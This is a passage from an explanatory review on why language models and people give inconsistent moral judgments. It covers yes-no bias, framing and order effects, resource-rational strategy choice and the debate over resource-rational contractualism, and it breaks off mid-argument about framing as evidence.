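# Resource-rational explanations of inconsistent moral judgments in language models

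## What is to be explained, and what would count as an explanation?

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many people ask them for moral advice, and the advice often depends on details that should not matter. A model may judge the same case differently when someone rewords the question, reverses the order of the options or asks it to answer with a letter instead of a word. Cognitive scientists have proposed that people make comparable errors because a mind with limited time and computing power is better off using shortcuts, which sometimes fail. Resource-rational explanations of moral inconsistency in language models apply that theory to machines. A broader family of explanations starts from the problem that developers trained the model to solve.

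Suppose a user gives a model a story about a doctor whose incurably ill patient asks for help to die. The user asks, "Do you approve of the doctor helping?" and tells the model to answer only yes or no. The model answers no. Another user sends the same story and asks, "Do you oppose the doctor helping?" The model answers no again. Its first answer is against helping and its second is in favour.

Real models give inconsistent moral judgments. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) took dilemmas from a study by the psychologists Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, and paired each original closing question with one about opposing the same act. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, answered no to both questions in about 94% of pairs when it had to reply without working through the case first.

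A person can neither approve of something nor oppose it. Huang treats the two questions as complements and concedes that forced yes-or-no answers cannot fully separate neutrality from inconsistency. Neutrality still seems a poor explanation for most cases, because when models stated a decision in their own words, two separate families of judge models found a definite commitment in 97.5% of the responses. However, at least one prompt told the model that it must decide, which weakens this evidence.

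### What counts as inconsistency

Researchers use "inconsistency" for random variation between repeated answers, shifts caused by wording, and different answers to cases that really differ. An explanation of one may not explain the others.

Chat systems usually pick their words partly by chance, so the same prompt can yield yes on one run and no on another. A model that answered by coin toss would answer no to both questions about the doctor a quarter of the time, and yes to both another quarter, without any bias towards either word. One pair of noes is therefore very weak evidence of a bias. Stronger evidence requires repeating the questions many times and finding that double noes clearly outnumber double yeses, or the reverse.

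Chance causes the smaller part of the inconsistency. Huang had models rate the acceptability of acts on numerical scales, varied the wording and the scale, and repeated each version. For the median model and setting, chance accounted for 9.8% of the spread across versions, and the form of the question for the other 90.2%. Averaging repeated answers to one version would therefore leave most of the spread in place. The amount of chance variation differs between models. When Huang resent identical prompts days or weeks later, Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer 98.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna 85.6%.

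Framing sensitivity is a change in judgment caused by a change in wording, order or format that leaves the facts of the case the same. If *p* is the probability that a model recommends an act under one wording and *q* the probability under another, random variation means that *p* is strictly between 0 and 1, while framing sensitivity means that *p* and *q* differ. The double no is an example of yes-no bias, a kind of framing sensitivity in which a model tends towards one answer word, so that reversing the question changes the act it recommends. Format alone can also change judgments. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers shifted when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not stand.

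Other experiments change the case itself. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a badly injured deer and a friend who could kill it to end its suffering. In one version, the friend waits for an instruction, and the model must say whether to give it. In the other, the friend will go ahead unless someone intervenes, and the model must say whether to intervene. If the model answers no both times, the deer stays in pain in the first version and dies in the second. The paper classes this as omission bias, a preference for harm that results from doing nothing over equal or smaller harm that results from acting. Answering yes both times is classed as action bias. One yes and one no are classed as consistent, because both answers favour the same outcome.

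The versions of the deer story differ in more than wording, however. The default course of events also changes, so acting means ordering a death in one version and preventing a death in the other. Many people see a moral difference between causing a death and letting one happen, and they can answer "no" to both versions without contradicting themselves. Whether that difference justifies their answers is a question for ethics. The design also has a practical weakness. Doing nothing always corresponds to the word "no", so a model that merely favours that word would score as having omission bias.

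A change in wording and a change in the situation can look much alike on the page. In an example from 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. "Do you leave to help?" and "Do you stay rather than help?" are about the same situation. Suppose instead that the meeting has not begun and you are already sitting beside your roommate. "Do you still go to the meeting?" is about a different situation, in which helping means staying where you are.

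### How a model arrives at a yes or a no

A language model works on tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. One common tokenizer, for example, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). In pretraining, developers run an enormous amount of text through the model and adjust its billions of internal numbers so that it better predicts each token from the ones before it. The trained model can then take any text and compute a probability for every token that could come next.

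Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on examples of instructions and good replies, collect ratings of its outputs from people or other AI systems, and use reinforcement learning to make highly rated outputs more likely. Pretraining and post-training train the model on different tasks and may affect its moral judgments differently. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that Cheung, Maier and Lieder found strong omission and yes-no biases in the chat version of Meta's Llama 3.1 but not in the version that had only been pretrained.

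A language model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. If the prompt allows only a yes or no, the model has to reach its moral judgment in the computation for a single token. Developers train some models to write out their reasoning before they answer. The model computes its answer from text that includes these reasoning tokens. Each one adds computation, time and expense, so their number serves as a measure of effort. This number can differ a good deal from the effort that a user requests. Huang found that, with the reasoning setting on low, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning tokens on 99.1% of calls, and GPT-5.6-Luna produced none on 60.5%.

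### Rules, outcomes and agreements

A moral strategy is a general way of reaching a moral judgment. Suppose a town bans garden watering during a drought, and a resident wants to water a small vegetable plot at night.

Someone who follows rules checks whether the ban covers the act, finds that it does, and says no. Cost-benefit reasoning means choosing the act with the best overall outcome, even if it breaks a moral rule. A few litres will make no noticeable difference to the reservoir and the vegetables will feed a family, so someone reasoning this way says yes.

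Agreement-based judgment depends on what the people affected could accept. One method is universalization, which *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) sums up as "what if everyone felt at liberty to do that?" If every household watered at night, the reservoir would run dry, so this method also rules it out. Another method is virtual bargaining, which means imagining what the affected people would agree to if they could negotiate. The neighbours might well accept an exception for families who depend on their plots for food.

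These strategies differ in the effort they take as well as the verdicts they give. Checking a rule takes little work, while imagining a negotiation requires some idea of what each neighbour wants and would give up. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, treat rules and outcome-weighing as less demanding ways to approximate what people would agree to, and argue that a sensible agent picks a strategy by weighing the value of a better answer against the effort of finding it. They draw on research into human moral thinking, but propose resource-rational contractualism as a design goal for AI. Whether existing models already work this way is a separate, empirical question.

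### Levels of explanation

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can study any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and the ideal solution to it. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures that approximate this solution, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. Marr used a cash register as an example. At the computational level, arithmetic explains why the total does not depend on the order in which the cashier enters the goods. The machine's method of carrying digits belongs to the algorithmic level, and its gears or circuits belong to the implementation level.

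*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models and recommends testing a model's answers against the axioms of a domain. In probability theory, for example, the probabilities of an event and its complement must add up to 1, and GPT-4's estimates often did not. If the questions about approving and opposing are complements, the probabilities of a yes to each should also add up to 1. For Sonnet 4.5, on the pairs described above, the sum was about 0.06.

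At the computational level, Ku and colleagues start from the training objective, the one part of the system that humans defined explicitly. Their main example is work by McCoy and colleagues, who reasoned that a system built to predict text would do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where frequency is irrelevant. Results from GPT-4, a model from 2023, matched this prediction. It counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but 17% of the time when the answer was 29. But Keller and Eisenmann point out that models show many behaviours that nobody managed to predict from the objective, the data and the architecture.

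For moral judgments, it is also hard to choose which problem the model should be treated as solving. If the problem is to judge the doctor's act correctly, an ideal solution ignores whether the question says "approve" or "oppose", and answering "no" to both can be a failure. If the problem is to predict human text or to earn high ratings, the same answers can be a success. An ideal solution may well use the wording in that case, because people may write "no" more often after some questions than others, or raters may prefer that answer.

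Resource-rational analysis explains behaviour as the best use of limited time, information and computation. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, place it between the computational and algorithmic levels and describe its steps. The researcher first states the problem and its ideal solution, ignoring resource limits, and then models the available computation as a set of basic operations and the resources each one uses. The researcher then derives the procedure that best balances accuracy against resource use, compares its predictions with behaviour, and revises the analysis.

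One application they describe concerns an agent that can only draw samples. Drawing a sample roughly means imagining one way things might turn out. When sampling takes almost no time, the best procedure is to draw many samples and choose the option with the highest expected value. As each sample takes longer, the best procedure shifts towards deciding on a single sample. If an option has a 70% chance of being the better one, an agent that decides this way picks it about 70% of the time. Its choices look erratic but make good use of limited time. This explains random variation, but not a consistent bias towards "no".

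### More than a new name for the behaviour

Lieder and Griffiths (2020) point out in *Resource-rational analysis* that infinitely many mechanisms could generate any given behaviour. Naming a bias rules out none of them. Saying that a model answered no twice because it has a yes-no bias just repeats the observation. Saying that it took a shortcut adds very little until someone specifies the shortcut, what it saves and why it leads to these errors and no others. Lieder and Griffiths similarly complain that psychologists have often invoked "bounded rationality" without saying what the bounds are, and have proposed so many heuristics that it is hard to predict which one people will use in a new situation.

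A resource-rational explanation has to state the problem, specify the limits and derive the best solution under them. Lieder and Griffiths take their definition of "best" from AI research, where a program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program that the machine could run would perform better. The explanation must also predict cases that played no part in building it. Otherwise, a theorist could adjust the assumed limits after every failure and make almost any pattern of answers look like the best use of limited resources. The psychologist John Anderson's older recipe for rational analysis carries this risk, because its last step is to iterate if the predictions are off and, as Griffiths and colleagues remark, it has no rule for when to stop.

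In the case of the doctor, a crude rule such as "never help anyone to die" saves effort, but it gives a no to "Do you approve?" and a yes to "Do you oppose?", which is coherent. Using a simple moral strategy does not by itself explain why a model would answer no to both. An explanation must also show how saving effort makes the answers depend on the wording. Perhaps the wording influences which strategy the model uses, or perhaps the model produces a likely answer word without applying any moral strategy.

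It is also unclear where a language model would economise. A model with its reasoning switched off cannot choose to work longer on a hard case, so any trade between effort and accuracy must have happened during training. Griffiths and colleagues expect their method to succeed only to the extent that evolution, development and learning have adapted a mind to use its resources well. For a language model, someone would have to show that training exerted a comparable pressure.

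If the inconsistency comes from limited computation, giving a model more room to reason should narrow the gap between its answers to the two wordings, including on dilemmas that were not used to fit the theory. A model that controls its own effort should also use more of it when more is at stake. If the model instead leans towards "no" because post-training rewarded such answers, that tendency could persist however much the model reasons.

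## How do resource-rational models explain human moral heuristics?

Psychologists built resource-rational models to explain people, so the human case is the best place to see such an explanation worked out in full. The models treat a moral heuristic, such as "never take what isn't yours", as one strategy among several that a person could use. Lieder and Griffiths express the trade-off between accuracy and effort as an objective: use the strategy *s* that makes

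E[*B*(*s*)] − *C*(*s*)

as large as possible. *B*(*s*) is the benefit of the judgment that the strategy leads to, E stands for the average over the ways things might turn out, and *C*(*s*) is the cost of the time and computation that the strategy takes.

### When more thought pays for itself

Suppose someone can judge a case either by a familiar rule or by virtual bargaining. The rule gives the right judgment 70% of the time and takes 1 unit of effort, while virtual bargaining is right 95% of the time and takes 6. Let the stakes, *S*, be how much better a right judgment is than a wrong one, in the same units as effort. On average, the rule is then worth 0.70*S* − 1 and bargaining is worth 0.95*S* − 6, so bargaining is better when the stakes exceed 20. For example, the rule is worth 6 and bargaining 3.5 when the stakes are 10, but 69 and 89 when the stakes are 100.

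The threshold is the extra cost of the better strategy divided by its extra accuracy, so it changes when either does. In an unfamiliar case, where the rule is right only half the time, bargaining is worthwhile once the stakes exceed about 11. If time pressure instead raises the cost of bargaining from 6 to 11, the threshold is 40. With less than 5 at stake, even checking the rule is not worth the effort, because tossing a coin between two options has almost no cost and is right half the time.

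Someone who follows the rule with 10 at stake will be wrong in 30% of cases but still does as well as those options allow. The same arithmetic predicts that the person's error rate will fall from 30% to 5% once the stakes pass the threshold.

This reasoning assumes a standard of right judgment, without which "70%" has no meaning. It also assumes that people know roughly how often each strategy meets that standard. Both the standard and this knowledge are hard to obtain in ethics.

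### Agreement as the ideal

In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues treat the ideal moral judgment as the one that rational people would agree on if everyone affected could negotiate. On their view, people have different interests and depend on one another's choices, and the function of morality is to settle the resulting conflicts to everyone's benefit.

To make "what they would agree on" precise, Levine and colleagues borrow a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. For each possible agreement, take what each side gains compared with having no agreement at all, and multiply the gains together. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement with the largest product. For two people with utilities *u*₁ and *u*₂, who would be left with *d*₁ and *d*₂ if the talks failed, it maximises

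(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂).

In an example from Levine and colleagues, two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. If the first person gets *x* tokens and neither gets anything without a deal, their gains are *x* and 2(10 − *x*) dollars. The product of these gains is largest at *x* = 5, where the first person gains $5 and the second $10. A judge who adds up benefits would instead give all ten tokens to the second person, because that creates $20 in total rather than $15. But the product would then be zero, and the first person would have no reason to agree. A judge who looks for an agreement would choose five tokens each, which Levine and colleagues think is closer to most people's idea of a fair split.

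The ideal is less attractive when one side has a good alternative to a deal. Suppose the second person will have $8 if the talks fail. Only that person's gains beyond $8 now count, and the solution shifts to 3 tokens for the first person and 7 for the second. The same reasoning implies that a worker with no other prospects should accept a very low wage from an employer who can easily hire someone else. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that many people find such a deal wrong even though both sides gain from it, and that contractualist theories often do not explain this intuition. They use the Nash solution only as an illustration. Other formal solutions exist, and real bargaining also depends on reputation, precedent and whether anyone can enforce the result.

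### Two ways to save effort

People cannot negotiate over every small conflict. Levine and colleagues describe two ways to approximate negotiation, which people can combine. People can approximate the terms of an agreement by settling on a reusable standard instead of negotiating each case. The standard may fix how much each person's interests count, or it may allow or forbid a type of act. People can also approximate the process by imagining a negotiation instead of holding one, or by reusing an earlier result.

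The table applies the scheme, mostly to the town with the watering ban.

| What the agreement covers | Negotiate in person | Imagine the negotiation | Reuse an earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| This one case | The neighbours meet to discuss one vegetable plot | Virtual bargaining: would they accept it if asked? | Precedent: they accepted a similar request last summer |
| How much each person's interests count | A health agency debates how to share out scarce treatment | Would the others feel that this choice values them enough? | Cost-benefit reasoning with weights that people have already settled |
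| Which acts are allowed | The council debates a ban | Universalization: what if everyone did it? | Follow the ban |

Of the options in the table, following an existing rule takes the least mental effort, because it doesn't require modeling other people's wishes or predicting what the act will cause. Cost-benefit reasoning requires predicting the act's effects but doesn't require negotiating with anyone.

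A rule has to be general enough to be worth remembering. Levine and colleagues imagine a ban on stealing from one particular woman in a floral dress, in one café, on 7 May. Such a rule might never give a wrong answer, but it would apply only once. At the other extreme, "Don't do anything!" applies everywhere but gives the wrong answer whenever action is needed. Useful rules lie in between, where the benefit of having a rule that applies often and takes little effort to use outweighs its occasional mistakes.

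Psychologists had long described moral rules as shortcuts, usually to the greatest total welfare. Treating them as shortcuts to what people would agree to can explain some judgments better. If rules approximated total welfare, a person should break a promise whenever someone else gains more than the promisee loses. Most people think the promisee must first release the person from the promise, as an agreement would require. Levine and colleagues also note that concern for others varies with role. A kindergarten teacher gives his pupils' needs great weight during the school day and much less when he visits his parents over the holidays. This makes sense if the weights come from what he has signed up for, but it is harder to derive from a principle that everyone's welfare counts equally.

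The idea that people imagine bargains began outside ethics, as a general theory of social decisions in Misyak and Chater's *Virtual bargaining* (2014). Standard game theory instead uses the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody can gain by changing their own choice alone. (This is different from the Nash bargaining solution.) Misyak and Chater tested their theory with a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Participants' choices fitted virtual bargaining but not the standard account.

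Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, applied the idea to moral judgment. In one story, a stranger offers someone a large sum, such as $1 million, to paint a neighbour's house blue while nobody can reach the neighbour. According to the review *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a substantial share of participants thought it acceptable to break the familiar rule that only the owner may alter a property, if the money was enough to compensate the neighbour. They were more willing to break it when the story described the neighbour as reasonable and likely to agree. They also thought it best for the payment to go to the neighbour. A model of virtual bargaining captured these judgments, but models based only on rules or only on total utility did not.

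Whether people care who receives the payment helps show how they are reasoning. Someone who asks whether the neighbour would have agreed has to care, whereas someone who adds up gains and losses has no obvious reason to, except perhaps that one person needs the money more. But the experiment concerns an unusual situation with an enormous windfall. It shows that people can reason about what the neighbour would have agreed to, but not that their everyday rules come from bargaining.

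### Do people think harder when more is at stake?

Many theories allow for both rules and exceptions, but a resource-rational theory must also predict when people will make the effort to find an exception. Levine and colleagues name three conditions. People should reason more carefully in unusual situations, where old agreements are a poor guide, and when a mistake would have serious consequences. People may also do so when they suspect that renegotiating would benefit them personally. For example, if an office rule gives a vacant room to the most senior person, a junior colleague with bargaining power has a motive to question it.

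The worked example covers the first two conditions, because an unusual case makes the rule less accurate and a serious one raises *S*. It doesn't cover the junior colleague's case, where the extra effort serves the colleague's own interests and doesn't necessarily bring the judgment closer to what everyone would accept.

In *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction about stakes. They gave participants a case that could be judged either by a standard rule or by simulating what two people would agree to, and varied how much was at stake. They used a probabilistic cognitive model to infer which process best accounted for each participant's answers, because researchers can observe only the judgments. Either process could produce a single "acceptable", but a pattern of answers across low and high stakes is more likely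 under one than the other.

About a third of participants behaved as the theory predicts, following the rule when the stakes were low and switching to virtual bargaining when they were high. Another third were best described as always following the rule, and the remaining third as always bargaining. Trujillo and colleagues also tested a model with the opposite prediction, that people work harder when less is at stake, but it did not fit the data. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024) had earlier found in *Resource-rational moral judgment* that higher stakes moved people towards more effortful reasoning, with mixed evidence for language models.

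The failure of the reversed model is good evidence that the stakes matter, and in the expected direction. But two-thirds of the participants did not switch at all, which is less encouraging for the theory. A defender can reply that thresholds differ between people. In the worked example, someone with a virtual bargaining cost of only 2 has a threshold of 4 and would bargain over almost everything, while someone with a cost of 31 has a threshold of 120 and might never bargain during an experiment. That could well be true, but unless researchers measure the costs separately, the same reply could explain any mixture of switchers and non-switchers, which invites the familiar objection that such models can fit anything.

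### Learning which strategy to trust

People don't start out knowing how often a moral rule is right, and working this out for every case would use up the effort that the rule saves. They could instead learn it from experience. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) tested whether they do in four experiments with 2,328 participants, reported in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*.

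Each participant went through 13 dilemmas, based on historical events, in which a moral rule favoured one option and cost-benefit reasoning favoured the other. In one, a ferry is sinking and a man frozen with fear or cold is blocking the rope ladder to the deck. Pushing him off would probably kill him and let the people below escape. After each choice, the participant read what happened and rated how good or bad it was.

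Maier and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of two worlds. In the first, the cost-benefit option always turned out well. For example, if you push a man off a ladder, the others climb to safety, and if you don't, everyone drowns. In the second, following the rule always turned out well. If you push the man, his foot catches and he takes the ladder down with him. If you don't, he soon stumbles and falls by himself, and the others get out.

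The participants adapted their choices to the world they were in. In the first experiment, the share choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 51.8% on the first dilemma to 68.2% on the last in the world where that option succeeded. In the other world, it fell from 55.7% to 44.3%. The later experiments replicated the effect on choices, but the effect on ratings of an act's moral rightness was less reliable. Maier and colleagues suggest this may be because some people took the rating question to be about the act itself, whatever its results.

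A tendency to answer "yes" or to favour inaction cannot easily explain the shift. In eight of the dilemmas, the question was whether to do what cost-benefit reasoning favours. In the other five, it was whether to do what the rule favours, such as quitting a job that involves animal experiments. Each strategy therefore favoured "yes" in some dilemmas and "no" in others. The deer stories of Lee and colleagues are not balanced in this way.

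What exactly did people learn, though? Someone who pushes the man with good results might conclude that cost-benefit reasoning works, or merely that it is better to act than to stand by. Maier and colleagues call learning about strategies "metacognitive" and learning about acting or not acting "behavioural". They wrote computational models of both kinds, and the simplest metacognitive model works as follows. It stores a value *Q* for each strategy. When a strategy has led to a decision and the person has rated the result *M*, on a scale from −1 to 1, the model updates the value of that strategy:

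new *Q* = *Q* + α(*M* − *Q*).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far one surprise moves the value. The probability of using cost-benefit reasoning on the next dilemma is

e^(τ*Q*_CBR) / (e^(τ*Q*_CBR) + e^(τ*Q*_rule)),

where a larger τ makes the choice follow the values more strictly. Suppose both values start at 0, α is 0.5 and τ is 2. If cost-benefit reasoning leads to a result that the person rates at 0.6, its value rises to 0.3, and the chance of using it next time goes from 50% to about 65%.

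One model, a model-free learner, keeps a running score for each strategy without representing why the strategy does well. A second model estimates the probability that each strategy will lead to a good result by adding observed successes and failures to a few imaginary starting cases. If it starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, three good results in a row bring the estimate to 80%. Maier and colleagues call this model-based learning. The behavioural models use the same equations but keep score for acting and not acting rather than for strategies, and two other models assume no learning. The researchers fitted all six models to each person's choices in the second, third and fourth experiments.

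The metacognitive models best explained the behaviour of 85.5% to 92.5% of participants, depending on the experiment, when cost-benefit reasoning succeeded, but only 27.9% to 41.9% when rules succeeded. The behavioural models accounted for most of the remaining participants when rules succeeded. The models without learning never accounted for more than 5.4%.

The asymmetry may arise because cost-benefit reasoning is one method that applies to every dilemma, while the relevant moral rule changed from dilemma to dilemma. Learning that it works out well to follow a rule against killing doesn't teach someone whether to follow a rule against fraud. People in the rule-friendly world could also have learned simply not to act. Inaction was the successful choice in eight of their 13 dilemmas, so a behavioural learner would drift towards it without learning anything about moral rules.

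People who had learned about strategies applied what they had learned to other tasks. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between two medical charities, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's decision. One charity, the cost-benefit option, promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine development. It received £97.70 on average from participants for whom cost-benefit reasoning had succeeded and £86.73 from the others. The difference was small and had borderline statistical support, and the third experiment, with more than twice as many people, found no reliable effect on donations across the whole sample. The effect did appear among participants whose choices showed metacognitive learning. It appeared again among such participants in the fourth experiment, where the donation task came about two hours later on average, in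 what looked like an unrelated study from another university.

The learning models track how good a strategy's results are but have no term for the effort of using it, so they capture only the benefit half of the resource-rational objective. The experiments therefore support the claim that people choose between moral strategies and adjust the choice to experience, but they do not show that anyone follows rules to save effort. Participants also got far better feedback than people get in everyday life, since it came at once and always favoured the same strategy. Maier and colleagues mention preliminary results suggesting that people still learn when the better strategy succeeds only 70% of the time.

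A follow-up, *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, tested how people learn from the outcomes of moral choices. In each of 125 trials, the participant chose whether to follow a rule or save the larger group, and the choice led by a common or a rare route to a good or bad outcome. When a choice turns out well by a rare route, a model-free learner repeats it, while a model-based learner sees that the other choice is more likely to produce the same result. Participants showed signs of both kinds of learning. Maier and colleagues had found evidence mainly for model-based learning in their earlier experiments, but those experiments were not designed to separate the two.

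### What do the shortcuts approximate?

Maier and colleagues think their results fit global consequentialism, the view that people should decide in whatever way has the best consequences, even if that means strictly obeying rules. This interpretation competes directly with the contractualist account. In June 2026, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the article by Levine, Chater, Tenenbaum and Cushman, including one by Maier and the same two colleagues.

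In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier argue that contractualism may not be the only theory of the function of morality that can unify rules, outcomes and agreements, since global consequentialism or a mixture of several moral aims can be combined with limited resources in the same way. The objective at the start of this section supports this, because it requires some benefit *B*(*s*) but does not specify which. The benefit could be closeness to a fair bargain or total welfare. In either case, a simple rule is better than a calculation that takes much more computation when little is at stake, so the findings on stakes cannot show which is correct.

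Cases where the two ideals conflict, such as the ten tokens and the neighbour's house, are more informative. The house case seems to favour bargaining, but a global consequentialist could answer that a community does better in the long run if its members ask what the owner would accept. The two theories then predict the same judgment about the house, so telling them apart requires evidence about how people acquire and revise their standards. Maier and colleagues provide some, since their participants changed strategy when the results were bad. Their dilemmas did not test whether people would change strategy because the affected parties would object.

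Other critics accept the contractualist ideal but dispute the mechanism, as in the commentary *Moral cognition is contractualist, but does not work by simulating a bargaining process*. A judgment can match the outcome of a bargain without anyone having imagined one. Levine and colleagues themselves say that people often reuse precedents and rules. If people did only that, their judgments might still be contractualist in content, but the demanding strategy at the centre of the stakes experiments would not exist in the form the theory describes. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) questions the ordering of strategies from least to most demanding, and argues that computational capacity alone does not determine which process people use.

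Several commentators deny that bargaining is the right ideal. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked participants about two scenarios with "rational" solutions of the kind Nash described. Over 80% considered the solution immoral in one scenario, and a plurality did in the other. These results weaken any claim that a bargaining solution is enough to make an outcome seem moral. But two scenarios can't show how often people judge bargaining solutions immoral, and Levine and colleagues had already conceded that they can in cases of exploitation. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, attribute the problem to conflating two traditions, one in which self-interested people strike the best deal they can get and another in which people look for principles they can justify to each other. They argue that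 when the parties have unequal power, only standards of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest can explain people's judgments.

Stanford and Poulin, in *The difference between street parking and slavery*, object that moral obligations do not feel like the terms of a deal, because people experience them as imposed from outside and not as something they are free to change or ignore. This is a serious problem for an account of moral experience, but less so for a theory of how people reach verdicts, because a person who inherits an old agreement as a rule may not know that anyone negotiated it.

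Researchers also dispute how well resource-rational contractualism explains people's moral judgments about animals and future generations, who cannot negotiate. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that Levine and colleagues understate how many judgments their theory has trouble with and overstate how many cause trouble for its rivals. Levine and colleagues do suggest ways to extend the theory to people who have nothing to bargain with. A shopkeeper may treat a passing tourist as politely as a regular customer because the habit carries over, or because generosity is good for a reputation. People may also imagine an agreement between parties who do not know which position they will occupy. Each suggestion is plausible, but together they make it easy to fit the theory to almost any act of concern after the fact.

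Some of the commentaries extend the theory. In *Delegation to legitimate authority as a resource rational mechanism*, Radkani and Saxe propose that people can also save the effort of negotiating by leaving the decision to a legitimate representative, a shortcut the original scheme lacks.

In *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues reply that the commentaries help clarify the theory's limitations, and use them to revise it. The original article had already excluded some judgments from the theory's scope, including the condemnation of acts that harm nobody and the duty to care for one's own children, which it attributes to evolution. These exclusions make the theory more believable but narrower.

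## Can those models explain why wording changes people's moral judgments?

Someone might sensibly follow a rule in one case and imagine a negotiation in another because the second is less familiar or has more at stake. But people also change their moral judgments when only the description of a case changes, and choosing between these two strategies does not obviously explain that.

### What the experiments found

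The best-known example is the disease problem from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). Officials expect a disease to kill 600 people and have to choose between two programmes. One group of participants read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a 1/3 probability of saving all 600 and a 2/3 probability of saving nobody. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a 1/3 probability that nobody would die and a 2/3 probability that all 600 would. The programmes are the same in both versions, but 72% of participants chose the first programme when they read about lives saved, compared with only 22% when they read about deaths.

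In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments that described moral choices in positive or negative terms. On average, the wording moved judgments by half a standard deviation. The estimate fell to 0.22 standard deviations after a correction for small studies that probably went unpublished because they found little effect. The typical effect is therefore real but small, and the disease problem produces a larger one than most other scenarios.

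The order in which people see cases also affects their judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, used versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts it to a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. In Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Each participant rated Switch and one of the other two, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). Switch averaged 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second. Push changed little, averaging 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second.

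The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. The philosophers were no more consistent than the others. In problems modelled on the disease problem, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when they first saw a description about deaths, and 32% did when they first saw one about lives saved. Even philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues, or said they had a stable opinion, showed effects of about the same size as the others. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), an earlier study by the same researchers, also found order effects of similar size in philosophers and non-philosophers. Some of its cases compared harmful acts with failures to help, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and not offering them your own.

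People generally judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples, estimated this omission bias at 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77). The bias was stronger in judgments of wrongness and blame than in decisions about what to do.

Omission bias is the easiest of these findings for a theory of strategy choice to explain, because acting and not acting are different events and a simple rule against killing applies only to acting. The disease problem is harder to explain this way because its two versions describe the same events.

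### Why choosing a strategy is not enough

In the resource-rational models, people use the strategy that best balances expected benefit against mental effort. If two wordings state the same facts and every strategy uses only those facts, each strategy has the same expected benefit and takes the same effort under both wordings. The models therefore predict that people will use the same strategy and reach the same verdict.

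Differences between people do not change this. If *P*(*s*) is the share of people who use strategy *s*, the share who choose the sure programme is

*P*(sure) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *P*(sure | *s*),

where the sum runs over all strategies. Neither term on the right depends on the wording. For example, suppose 40% of people follow a rule against gambling with lives, and the other 60% count expected survivors. The programmes each save 200 people on average, so the counters toss a coin. The model predicts that 70% will choose the sure programme, which is very close to the 72% in the "saved" version. But it also predicts 70% in the "die" version, where the real figure was 22%. Adding more randomness would make individuals less consistent without pushing the majority from one programme to the other.

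The effort of reading, which a defender could cite, probably does not explain the shift. Someone who counts survivors has to subtract 400 from 600 in the "die" version, and this slight extra effort might lead a few people to use another strategy. But it is hard to believe that one subtraction changes the choices of half the participants, and the extra effort does not by itself make the gamble more attractive. To predict a shift in a particular direction, the theory needs some way for the words to affect the information a strategy uses.

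### The choice of words as evidence

Speakers do not pick their descriptions at random. In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie distinguish two kinds of equivalence between descriptions. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is, and information equivalent if the speaker's choice between them gives the listener no information relevant to the decision. They argue that rationality requires people to treat two descriptions alike only if the descriptions are information equivalent.

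Let *C* be some relevant fact, such as that a medical treatment has an unusually high death rate, and let "A" and "B" be two logically equivalent descriptions of the treatment. If speakers are more likely to say "A" when *C* is true,

*P*("A" | *C*) > *P*("A" | not *C*),

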